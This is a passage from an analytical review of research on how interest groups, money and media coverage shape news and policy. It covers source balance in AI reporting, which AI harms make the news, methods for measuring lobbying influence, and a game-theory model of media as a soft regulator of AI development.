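In the best-known case, climate change, researchers have found that news coverage favours business and one side of the argument. Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, used plagiarism-detection software to trace press releases in climate coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* from 1985 to 2014. Her sample contained 1,768 releases, according to the Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020). DeSmog, a news site that covers climate change,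 reported that the newspapers cited 14 percent of the releases that opposed climate action and about 7 percent of those that supported it. Releases from scientific and technical organisations were the least likely to be cited. The newspapers cited about 16 percent of releases from business coalitions and trade associations, compared with 9 percent from other kinds of organisation.

Wetts compared releases that organisations had sent out, so the number opponents sent can't explain their higher rate. But her result concerns the odds for each release, and people have misreported it as a finding about the total, as in The Independent's *Climate deniers get twice the news coverage of pro-climate messages, study finds*. As the article notes, only about 10 percent of the releases opposed action. Newspapers would have cited about 25 of those roughly 177 releases. Even if only half of the whole sample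 had supported action, 7 percent of that half would be about 62. Supporters got more releases into the news than opponents did, though at a much lower rate.

In Wetts's view, reporters gave opponents extra space because they were trying to be balanced. A reporter who wants a second opinion has few opponents to choose from, which would raise each one's odds of coverage. De Bruycker and Beyers (2015) found a similar pattern on other subjects in *Balanced or biased?*, which covered 125 legislative proposals by the European Commission and 379 organisations that had made public statements about them. Attention looked fairly balanced overall, but organisations that opposed a proposal received significantly more than others. Part of the advantage Wetts found may therefore come from opposing something, whoever does it. If so, campaigners would have the same advantage when they oppose a proposal,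 such as a bill to preempt state laws.

### How much does money explain?

Rich groups may get more coverage because reporters prefer them, or because they are active on more of the issues that reporters write about. A group's total coverage doesn't show which explanation is right. In *From Policy Interest to Media Appearance* (2020), Binderkrantz, Halpin and Pedersen asked Danish and British groups which policy areas they lobbied in, then checked which of them appeared in news about those areas. Among groups active in the same area, those with more resources still got more media access, but the differences between types of group disappeared. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from unequal lobbying resources, and that journalists do not discriminate by the kind of interest a group represents.

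If that is correct, a well-funded environmental group should do about as well in the news as a well-funded trade association. Coverage could still be unfair, because the comparison includes only groups that already exist and lobby. It leaves out Olson's unorganised consumers, who neither lobby nor appear in the news.

In the North Carolina study, Andrews and Caren scored each article by how often and how prominently it mentioned a group. A single mention in an article of average length scored 1, and the score doubled if the article was on the front page and doubled again if it had a picture. They then compared groups while holding many other characteristics constant, and found that groups with more staff got more attention. Their estimates also imply that groups which took part in demonstrations got about 2.7 times as much attention as similar groups that did not. Each extra point on a five-point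 scale of confrontational strategy, which covered lawsuits, boycotts and disruption, was associated with about 38 percent less attention.

Groups with 400 to 3,199 members received nearly ten times as much media attention as groups with 1 to 29 members. But groups with no members received about five times as much as groups with 1 to 29, and more than groups with 30 to 399. Andrews and Caren suspect that groups without members compensate with professional expertise. Only about 13 organisations had 1 to 29 members, so these ratios are rough.

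Grömping doubts that money matters much in itself. He surveyed the election-monitoring groups about how they used their resources. The strongest predictor of coverage was media effort, meaning how often a group published reports, contacted journalists and wrote opinion articles. Groups that concentrated on elections also got more coverage in the domestic press, as did groups with more specialised staff and more formal management. Once he accounted for coverage at the previous election, a group's budget, paid staff and volunteers no longer predicted its coverage. He argues that a poor group can make up for a lack of money by approaching reporters persistently and knowing one subject very well.

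This would be encouraging for small campaigns, but the evidence has weaknesses. Only 41 percent of the groups answered the survey, and the statistical models rest on 188 to 273 groups. Controlling for earlier coverage may also hide part of money's effect. A group might have hired a press officer before the previous election, got into the news then, and been familiar to reporters ever since. Its money bought the coverage, but in the model this would appear as an effect of earlier coverage. Grömping had a good reason to include this control, since coverage can itself attract donors. It is hard to account for both possibilities with data of this kind. Media effort and specialised staff are also not clearly substitutes for money, since somebody usually has to pay for them.

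Andrews and Caren, by contrast, found a link between media effort and more coverage that was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for staff, membership and other characteristics. But they asked only whether a group had issued press releases, had contacted local reporters and had reporters as acquaintances. The typical group could answer yes to all three, so the measure could hardly separate groups that sought coverage often from those that did so occasionally. Grömping asked how often groups did such things, which is a better test.

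De Bruycker and Beyers also rejected the idea that resources explain coverage. But their sample included only organisations that had already made public statements on a European proposal, and money may have affected which organisations were able to do so. Overall, the evidence suggests that money helps mainly by paying for people who know the subject and deal with reporters. A group with little money can do some of this work by narrowing its focus, but volunteers working in their spare time will struggle to keep it up.

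Media coverage also depends on press freedom. Grömping found that where the press was free, election monitors became more likely to get coverage as electoral malpractice got worse, but that worse malpractice went with less coverage where reporters faced repression.

### Has social media narrowed the gap?

The equalisation hypothesis is that posting online helps poor groups most because it costs little. The rival normalisation hypothesis is that rich groups will have the advantage online too, because they can pay people who are good at it. Vesa, Poutanen and colleagues (2020) tested both in *An Effective 'Weapon' for the Weak?*, using a survey of 1,127 Finnish interest groups and a count of their appearances in two leading newspapers.

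Traditional press work predicted newspaper coverage far better than digital activity did. Each additional point on a four-point scale of how often a group contacted journalists, issued press releases or held press conferences was associated with about twice as many newspaper appearances. Digital activity had no detectable effect overall, although blogging was associated with more appearances for groups with roughly three to nine employees working on advocacy. Smaller groups saw no such benefit, and neither did the largest, probably because reporters call them anyway.

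Small groups had more success getting their issues covered. Among groups with at most two advocacy employees, those that posted videos more often were more likely to say that the media had often taken up an issue because of their work. Vesa and colleagues suggest that a post can spread among ordinary users and alert journalists to an issue, but that journalists under time pressure then rely on familiar sources. A small group may therefore get its issue into the newspaper, but the article may quote a better-known organisation.

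The groups rated their own success and may have overstated it. The newspaper count also ended in June 2014, while the survey began in November 2015 and asked about the previous year, so the groups were describing what they did online after the coverage had appeared. An American study found that Twitter did little for advocacy groups' news coverage, but an Israeli one found a strong link between digital activity and media success. All of these studies were published or collected their data before TikTok became popular, and short videos are the kind of content that seemed to help the poorest Finnish groups.

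## Whose voices appear in news about AI?

News about AI has drawn heavily on companies as sources. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, nearly twice the share of academics and six times that of government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

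Industry made up the largest share of sources, but only a third of the total. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which published the research, misreported this as a third of articles in its announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The choice of stories probably explains much of industry's lead. A reporter covering a product launch will quote the company and has little reason to call a civil rights lawyer.

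### Academics with company ties

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, then looked more closely at the academics. They listed the 150 most cited AI researchers with university email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States, and searched coverage from 114 news outlets since 1980 for their names. The 49 researchers with ties to industry had 18.3 percent of the academic citations but received 64.8 percent of the news mentions. More than half of the 300 had no mentions, and in each country the ten most-mentioned researchers received at least 70 percent of the mentions.

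In a statistical model that also accounted for field, career length, gender and citations, researchers with an industry tie had 34.6 times as many mentions as those without one in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States. Brennen and colleagues warn that the model is very uncertain. The raw shares imply smaller but still large gaps, of roughly 8 times in Britain and 11 times in the United States. Citations by other academics had no detectable relation to news coverage.

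Company press offices may account for part of the gap. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some reporters also admitted reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so one appearance can lead to several more. But the causation could also run the other way, because technology companies have been hiring prominent researchers, some of whom may already have been well known to reporters.

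These ties make the 2018 figures harder to interpret, because some of the academics who made up 17 percent of sources may also have worked for AI companies. If so, the share of independent experts was below 17 percent. The list of highly cited researchers can't be used to estimate how far below, since reporters also quote many academics who are not on it.

### Who gets quoted since ChatGPT?

AI became a far bigger news story after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025 (JRC, 2025). The JRC analysed topics and narratives, but few researchers have counted who speaks in such articles.

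In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a public interest firm that studies the politics of technology, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. Government, academia, civil society and everyone else made up the rest. Among all the people mentioned, whether or not they were quoted, 61 percent worked in commercial technology and 3.5 percent worked for civil society organisations.

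Barakat also examined how the newspaper described these people. Articles tended to call company staff "AI experts", but one called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Another reported that "civil society groups and academics" feared competition with China would weaken regulation, but did not name any of them. When a court dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the *Times* quoted the centre's chief executive on its right to do research, but the article was mainly about Musk and went on to discuss his other lawsuits.

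Barakat's figures come from one newspaper over three months, and she does not give the number of articles. Her organisation wants newsrooms to use a wider range of sources, so it has a stake in the finding. None of this makes the count wrong, but the 67 percent share could be quite different in a quarter dominated by a court case or a bill in Congress.

A larger German study, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller imbalance. It analysed articles about ChatGPT and similar tools in ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024, partly by computer and partly by hand. Scientists and entrepreneurs were the two largest groups of speakers and appeared almost equally often.

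Lüders and colleagues then sorted speakers by what they knew instead of where they worked. They distinguished practical experience of building AI, scientific knowledge of how it functions, and professional skill in assessing its effects. Business was ahead on this measure, because practical expertise, often tied to AI companies, was by far the most common. The newspapers quoted many scientists but gave readers few independent judgements of how well the technology works. A German campaigner who wanted a newspaper to challenge a company's claims would therefore have had few suitable experts to draw on, even though scientists and business people appeared almost equally often.

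The interpretation of an older American study also depends on the choice of categories. Chuan and colleagues (2019) found that, of 399 newspaper articles on AI, 64.7 percent cited people from companies, 29.1 percent cited researchers and 23.6 percent cited other experts, such as ethicists. Lüders and colleagues add the last two figures and conclude that experts and business were nearly balanced. But an article that cited both a researcher and an ethicist would count twice in that sum, so the share of articles citing any expert may have been well below the share citing a company source.

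These figures do not show that the industry share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the British one covers distinct sources in six outlets and Barakat's covers people quoted in a single American newspaper with a large business section. Companies were still among the leading sources in both the *New York Times* and the German press after ChatGPT's release, though scientists were close behind or level only in Germany. Both counts stop by April 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53, and reporters who cover legislation may well call more campaigners and officials than reporters who cover products.

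Most of this research also concerns newspapers read by educated people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the *New York Times* was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, although the wider public tends to get its news from free websites. Officials may read the *Times* more than most people do, which makes it relevant to policy, but its coverage can't show how television, local papers or the tabloids report on AI.

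News that features industry sources does not always favour the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that AI could "go quite wrong", and Musk has said that it may be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Executives can also appear in articles that criticise them. Still, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concludes from a review of the research that coverage is generally positive and often takes companies' claims at face value. He cites a Canadian study that found that established media included very few critical voices and treated AI more as business news than as science. Nielsen co-wrote the 2018 British study, but he also relies on a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 publications. Most of these reported favourable coverage and an economic focus.

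### Which harms make the news?

Two 2025 studies by the same three researchers measure which harms reporters wrote about in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms. Neither counts sources, so they cannot show whether a company, a campaigner or a victim raised the subject.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 42,853 articles from 27 countries, of which 16,312 reported at least one negative effect of AI. Half of these 16,312 covered "societal risks", mainly economic harm (25.3 percent) and deception or manipulation (18.5 percent). A third covered legal and rights-related risks, including privacy (13.6 percent) and discrimination (13.0 percent). Existential risk, which here includes human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24 percent, and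 environmental damage in 1.86 percent.

These percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. Existential risk appeared in under 3 percent of all the articles Allaham and colleagues collected. All of these figures are approximate, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders and, on a test sample, put about 15 percent of the harms in a plainly wrong category.

The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries and uses broader categories, for which the model's classifications matched human judgements more reliably. The figures below are percentages of each country's articles, and an article can count in more than one column.

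| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

A campaigner on jobs or inequality would therefore have found more coverage to build on in South Africa than in Israel. In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2 percent of those from left-wing outlets. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of articles on the right and 36.7 percent on the left, but centre-right outlets covered it most, at 40.2 percent. The right-wing figures are based on only about 460 articles.

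Discrimination also appeared in a larger share of articles from right-wing outlets (36.1 percent) than from left-wing ones (24.9 percent). The right-wing coverage was often about discrimination against conservatives, or Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested after a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant. A civil rights group and a conservative group could therefore both cite heavy press interest in AI bias while wanting opposite rules.

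Coverage of AI safety divided similarly. Left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. In the 27-country sample, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than in those from left-wing outlets (6.8 percent).

The two samples probably share many articles, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also exclude most articles behind paywalls. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they selected for the 27-country study, so their results provide little evidence about the *New York Times* readers in Barakat's case.

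### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that talk of human extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Nielsen attributes a version of this argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic". She objects to journalism that emphasizes possible extinction and in effect diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. The argument matters for advocacy because groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about civil rights often approach the same reporters and legislators.

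In the 27-country study, articles about privacy and about discrimination were each nearly twice as common as articles about existential risk, and articles about economic harm were more than three times as common. This is evidence against the claim that extinction dominates the news, but critics are right that the environment got even less coverage than extinction did. Article counts also don't measure prominence. A front-page warning from a famous scientist may attract more readers than several inside-page stories about biased software.

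The totals don't show whether coverage of one subject displaced coverage of another. A better test would compare weeks when extinction was suddenly in the news, such as those after the open letters of 2023, with the weeks before. If coverage of discrimination fell when extinction coverage rose, that would support the critics. If both rose together, the warnings may have increased demand for AI stories of every kind.

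Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether news about catastrophic AI risk makes readers less concerned about immediate harms, in three survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

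This is good evidence that readers can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, since people in the survey saw only a few headlines. It also doesn't cover editors and legislators, who have limited space and time. A newspaper that assigns its only AI reporter to cover extinction risk has to drop something else, and a committee that spends its session on catastrophic risk may never reach facial recognition, even if voters care about both.

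### Money between AI and the press

News organisations have their own, differing financial interests in AI. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Times* of London and the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, but later licensed its work to Amazon.

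A publisher that sells articles to an AI company has a reason to keep that company happy, and one that is suing an AI company has a reason to want stricter rules, at least on copyright. In a speech urging other publishers to fight AI platforms, *Times* publisher A. G. Sulzberger also stressed the newspaper's "respectful partnerships with tech companies" and its own use of AI (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*). The *Times* discloses its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI. The three months Barakat studied began just after the newspaper sued, and most of the people it quoted still worked in technology, so the dispute did not stop it from quoting the industry.

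Licensing can also affect which journalism people see. In *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, analysed the news sources of four leading AI tools. ChatGPT's top three sources were *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*, while the BBC ranked below GB News and *Marie Claire*. IPPR argues that AI companies pay some outlets and use others' work for free, and that their tools favour the paid outlets and leave out those that block access. If so, campaigners could gain or lose an audience because of contracts they had no part in, even if reporters cover them as before.

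AI companies have other links to the media. Musk's xAI bought X, where many journalists look for stories, in March 2025. OpenAI gave $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk and also funds journalism. It is one of several philanthropies that support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work at established outlets. Tarbell names its funders and says they have no input into the reporting. Even if that is true, funders can increase coverage of AI by paying for more reporters.

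AI companies and advocacy groups also pay social media creators. Microsoft has hired creators to promote its Copilot assistant, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded creators who make videos about AI's dangers. Viewers may mistake such videos for independent commentary if creators do not disclose the payment.

To show that a financial tie changed an outlet's coverage, researchers would need to compare its sources and subjects before and after the deal or fellowship with those of similar outlets that had no such tie. Allaham and colleagues sorted outlets by country and politics, and Barakat studied only one outlet, so their results cannot show whether the money affected coverage.

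## Does news coverage change government decisions?

Companies and a few familiar groups get most of the press coverage, but this affects AI rules only if officials would have decided differently without that coverage. Nobody can observe the decision they would have made, so researchers have to estimate it. The best evidence that coverage changes government decisions comes from foreign disaster relief, and it is doubtful how far that evidence applies to regulation.

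### How do researchers measure influence?

A group has influence if its efforts bring a decision closer to what it wants. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews the three main ways researchers find out whether this happened.

Process tracing means following a decision step by step, through documents and interviews, to see what a group asked for, which officials it reached and how they responded. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. She cited the group's access to leading decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activities. A researcher who knows a case this well can weigh rival explanations. But private conversations rarely leave a record, so the researcher may miss real influence.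 Interviews can also mislead, because lobbyists have reasons to claim credit and officials like to say they weren't influenced.

Another method is to ask lobbyists or outside observers who was influential. The answers, which researchers call attributed influence, are easy to collect and can reflect influence through any channel, including election campaigns and officials' fear of losing investment. But they measure reputation rather than actual influence, and reputations can conflict. In European trade policy, according to Dür, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

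Preference attainment is the closeness between what a group asked for and what it got. Researchers can calculate it for hundreds of groups at once, but on its own it gives a group credit for luck. To separate luck from influence, they need an estimate of what would have happened if the group had done nothing:

influence = |goal − outcome expected without the group| − |goal − actual outcome|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts. Suppose officials are deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a licence for every model). A safety group wants 80, a trade association wants 20, and the officials choose 75. They would have chosen 75 even if the safety group had stayed silent, but 90 if the trade association had stayed silent.

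| | Goal | Outcome without its efforts | Actual outcome | Final distance from goal | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 80 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Trade association | 20 | 90 | 75 | 55 | 70 − 55 = 15 |

The safety group got nearly everything it wanted without having any influence on the rules. The trade association made the rules 15 points milder, though they were still much stricter than it wanted. Influence can also be negative. If the safety group's protests had irritated officials into choosing 60, its score would have been 5 − 20, or −15.

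A group's influence is harder to measure when others campaign for the same outcome. Suppose either of two safety groups could have persuaded officials to move from 40 to 75 without the other's help. Removing one group would not change the outcome, so each scores zero, although together they moved it by 35 points. This problem often arises with AI bills, since dozens of organisations may support the same text.

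Nobody can observe what the outcome would have been without a group's efforts, so some researchers use the reversion point instead. This is whatever would apply if negotiators failed to agree, often the existing law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of a group's success depend on whether researchers take this point into account. But the reversion point can be a poor estimate of what would have happened without the group. If the old law in the example stood at 20, the safety group would seem to have gained 55 points, even though officials would have given it all of them anyway.

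Interest groups can also influence policy without any visible lobbying for researchers to measure. Dür suggests that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes farm policy reforms. A researcher who started from the published proposal would find little lobbying and might conclude that the farmers had little power.

### What happens when other stories crowd out a disaster?

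Comparing government action on issues in and out of the news does not show the effect of coverage, because serious problems attract both reporters and officials. Officials also tell reporters about problems they already plan to address. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) avoided both difficulties by studying 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance responded to 19 percent of them, and American television networks covered about 10 percent in their evening news.

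Evening bulletins have a fixed length, so a big story pushes others out. In May 1999, a storm reportedly killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had reported a storm of similar size in India. Two days later, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

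Two storms could differ in ways that nobody recorded, so Eisensee and Strömberg looked across the whole sample for disasters that coincided with the Olympic Games, or with periods when the networks spent unusually long on their top three stories. Neither should affect how much harm a disaster does in another country. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. The pattern held after they accounted for the numbers killed and affected, the country, the type of disaster and the time of year.

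Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that, across all disasters, news coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. The worst disasters get help anyway, and many small ones never will. For borderline disasters that reach the news only on slow days, they estimate a much larger effect, around 70 points. That figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 25 points. When they used the Olympics alone, they got 110 points, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 100.

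The Olympics probably don't affect relief just by distracting officials as well as reporters. The result held when the two economists removed the Games that had caused political disputes, and relief also varied with the pressure on news time in fairly quiet periods. Ambassadors are unlikely to become more generous simply because there is little other news on television.

This is good evidence that news coverage can change a government decision, but this decision was unusually easy to change. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without new legislation, and flood victims abroad have few organised opponents in Washington. A bill on frontier AI needs a majority and has to survive months of lobbying by companies that would bear its costs.

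Voters may also reward help after a disaster more than prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. AI rules on testing and incident reporting are closer to preparedness than to relief. If voters treat AI the same way, politicians will have more reason to respond to an accident than to prevent one, however much coverage warnings receive.

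Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell why coverage influenced government decisions. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, or politicians may have wanted good publicity. Officials may also have taken coverage as a sign that the public cared, in which case a campaign group could influence officials through the news without persuading voters.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, by Snyder and Strömberg, finds that US representatives get less coverage when their districts fit badly with local newspaper markets. Voters in these districts were less likely to recall their representative's name, and the lack of coverage also affected what politicians did and the policies that followed. But the study concerns regular reporting on politicians, so a group that gets one story about AI into a newspaper cannot expect the same effect.

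### Do news stories start a public debate?

Coverage might also work more slowly, by getting people to talk about an issue until politicians take notice. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) used a randomised experiment to test whether coverage gets people talking. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 rounds, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose which week the articles would run. They used the other week to estimate how much people would have discussed the area anyway.

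An average of about three extra articles increased Twitter posts on the whole policy area by 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week, posts rose by about 10 percent. That was 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7 percent of a normal day's total. Opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

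Even small outlets can get people across a large country talking about a policy area. A campaign group that cannot interest the *New York Times* may still benefit from simultaneous coverage in several specialist magazines. But King and colleagues did not measure whether any official changed a decision. They also chose subjects that could wait and weeks when they expected little other news, so their figures may not apply to a breaking story about an AI accident.

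News coverage can increase discussion of an issue without changing people's minds. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments conducted with Focus Online, a large German news site, with more than 15,000 participants in total. The experiments compared the effects of true and false news about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether the news was true strongly affected what readers believed about the facts but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they preferred, at least in the short term.

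Some participants saw the news in the section for sponsored content, which almost anyone can buy. They learned only modestly less than participants who saw it in the news section. Paid media may therefore be nearly as useful as earned media for teaching readers facts.

If AI follows the same pattern, an article about a dangerous model will inform readers without changing the rules they want. It could still worry politicians, who may expect people to vote on the issues they talk about. However, the German experiments compared true stories with false ones, rather than coverage with no coverage, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the press reports on a danger that most readers have never heard of.

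### When does coverage help a lobby group?

A news story can influence officials without helping the group that appears in it. *Blessing or curse for advocacy?* (2019), by the political scientist Iskander De Bruycker, examined 125 EU legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, using 3,557 media statements and interviews with more than 200 policy practitioners. It measured how far groups achieved their goals in two ways, one based on interviews with lobbyists and the other on interviews with European Commission spokespersons.

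Taking part in a media debate made no significant difference to a group's success. Groups did better when the news presented their goals as in the interest of citizens, consumers or the European public, which happened for about 19 percent of them. This helped business lobbies as well as citizen groups. An association that opposes AI audits because they would cost its members money might therefore gain nothing from just being in the news, but do better if it argued that audits would raise prices for consumers.

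De Bruycker argues that coverage can also reduce a group's chances if its message does not fit the public interest. Schattschneider's account of conflict suggests that this could happen because publicity draws in onlookers, who may join the other side. The results support the benefit more clearly than the harm, because a finding that most appearances didn't help does not show that they hurt.

Groups benefited from public-interest messages mainly when they had sought attention, for example by holding press conferences or organising protests. Groups that were covered without seeking it did not benefit from such messages. De Bruycker concludes that lobbyists' strategies matter more than journalists' choices. But groups that run large public campaigns may also be better at private lobbying, and officials may have responded to that. Or lobbyists may talk about the public interest more when the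 public already agrees with them. A measure of preference attainment cannot rule out either explanation.

### Does public support explain who wins?

Politicians who follow public opinion will often give popular groups what they want, and Dür warns that researchers may then overestimate those groups' influence. *Walking a tightrope between representing organizational constituencies and the general public* (Willems, 2021) reviews many studies in which policy usually matched public preferences, especially on prominent issues. Few of them included interest groups, so these studies cannot show whether a popular group's campaign made any difference when it got what it wanted.

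Willems's research on Belgium examines whether groups' positions match citizens' preferences, whether public support helps groups get onto advisory councils and into the news, and whether it affects their success. Public support could matter because officials follow the polls anyway, in which case the group has no influence of its own. But officials may also ignore what most people want until a group makes that politically damaging. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare equally popular demands with and without an active campaign.

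Lobbyists' appeals to the public interest are a poor guide to what the public supports. De Bruycker warns that lobbyists may disguise their own interests as the public's, and he calls for research on whether their claims match what people think. An AI company and its critics can both claim to speak for consumers, and a reporter can test those claims by asking for a poll.

### Does attention weaken the advantage of wealth?

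Culpepper expected business to lose much of its advantage when the public pays attention. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) tested a similar idea in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, using a survey of 183 lobbyists on 41 EU issues between June 2017 and August 2018. They counted a group as influential if it said it was and at least one other group agreed. They used a statistical model to predict how likely groups of different sizes were to be influential.

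| Staff | Issues with little media attention | Issues with a lot of media attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 70% | 7% |

Stevens and De Bruycker think that officials depend on technical information, which costs money to gather, when an issue gets little attention, but that on prominent issues they want to know what the public will accept, which a small group can tell them cheaply. This may help explain why De Bruycker's earlier study found that resources made no difference. If money helps on issues that get little attention and hurts on prominent ones, the average effect across both could be near zero.

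The contrast is probably too sharp to take literally. The survey averaged fewer than five respondents per issue, so the predictions for very small and very large groups may rest on few cases. It also measured reputation, so when an issue is heavily covered, lobbyists may name the group they keep reading about, even if officials ignored it. And the issues that attract reporters may differ in other ways, such as being easier to understand, so attention itself may not have caused the change.

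### Could bad publicity do the work of regulation?

News coverage can also change what companies do without a government decision. After Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from criticising it, OpenAI removed the clauses. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and uses game theory to examine when publicity could push developers towards safe products.

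The players in their model are developers and users. A developer chooses whether to build a safe product, which costs extra, and earns money whenever a user adopts the product. Users gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable media usually identify unsafe developers correctly but cost something to use, while unreliable media are free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

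In one set of simulations, adoption adds 0.4 to a developer's payoff and safety subtracts 0.1. A safe product adds 0.4 to a user's payoff and an unsafe one subtracts 0.8. Reliable media are right 90 percent of the time, and using them subtracts 0.05 from the user's payoff. The average payoffs are as follows.

| What the user does | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
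|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follows unreliable media | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follows reliable media | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A developer earns more from a safe product than an unsafe one only when enough users follow reliable media. If all users do, the condition is (2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the media are right, *b* is the value of being adopted and *c* is the cost of safety. With the figures above, the media have to be right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

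Players in the model tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs than their own. Once nearly all products are safe, users who adopt every product get 0.40, while users who pay for news get only 0.31. Users then stop paying for news, developers start making unsafe products, and reliable news becomes valuable again. In many runs, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

Other populations collapsed until nobody built safe products and nobody adopted any. No player can then do better by changing strategy alone, since a user who starts following reliable media gets −0.13 instead of 0 and a developer who switches to safety gets −0.10. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting points, and 38.6 percent ended this way. With one set of payoffs, a population that began with half its developers building safely kept cycling, but one that began with 45 percent collapsed. Smaller simulated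 populations could recover if players sometimes tried strategies at random. In the main simulations, cooperation also broke down when safety cost a developer more than about 0.25, or reliable news cost a user more than about 0.35.

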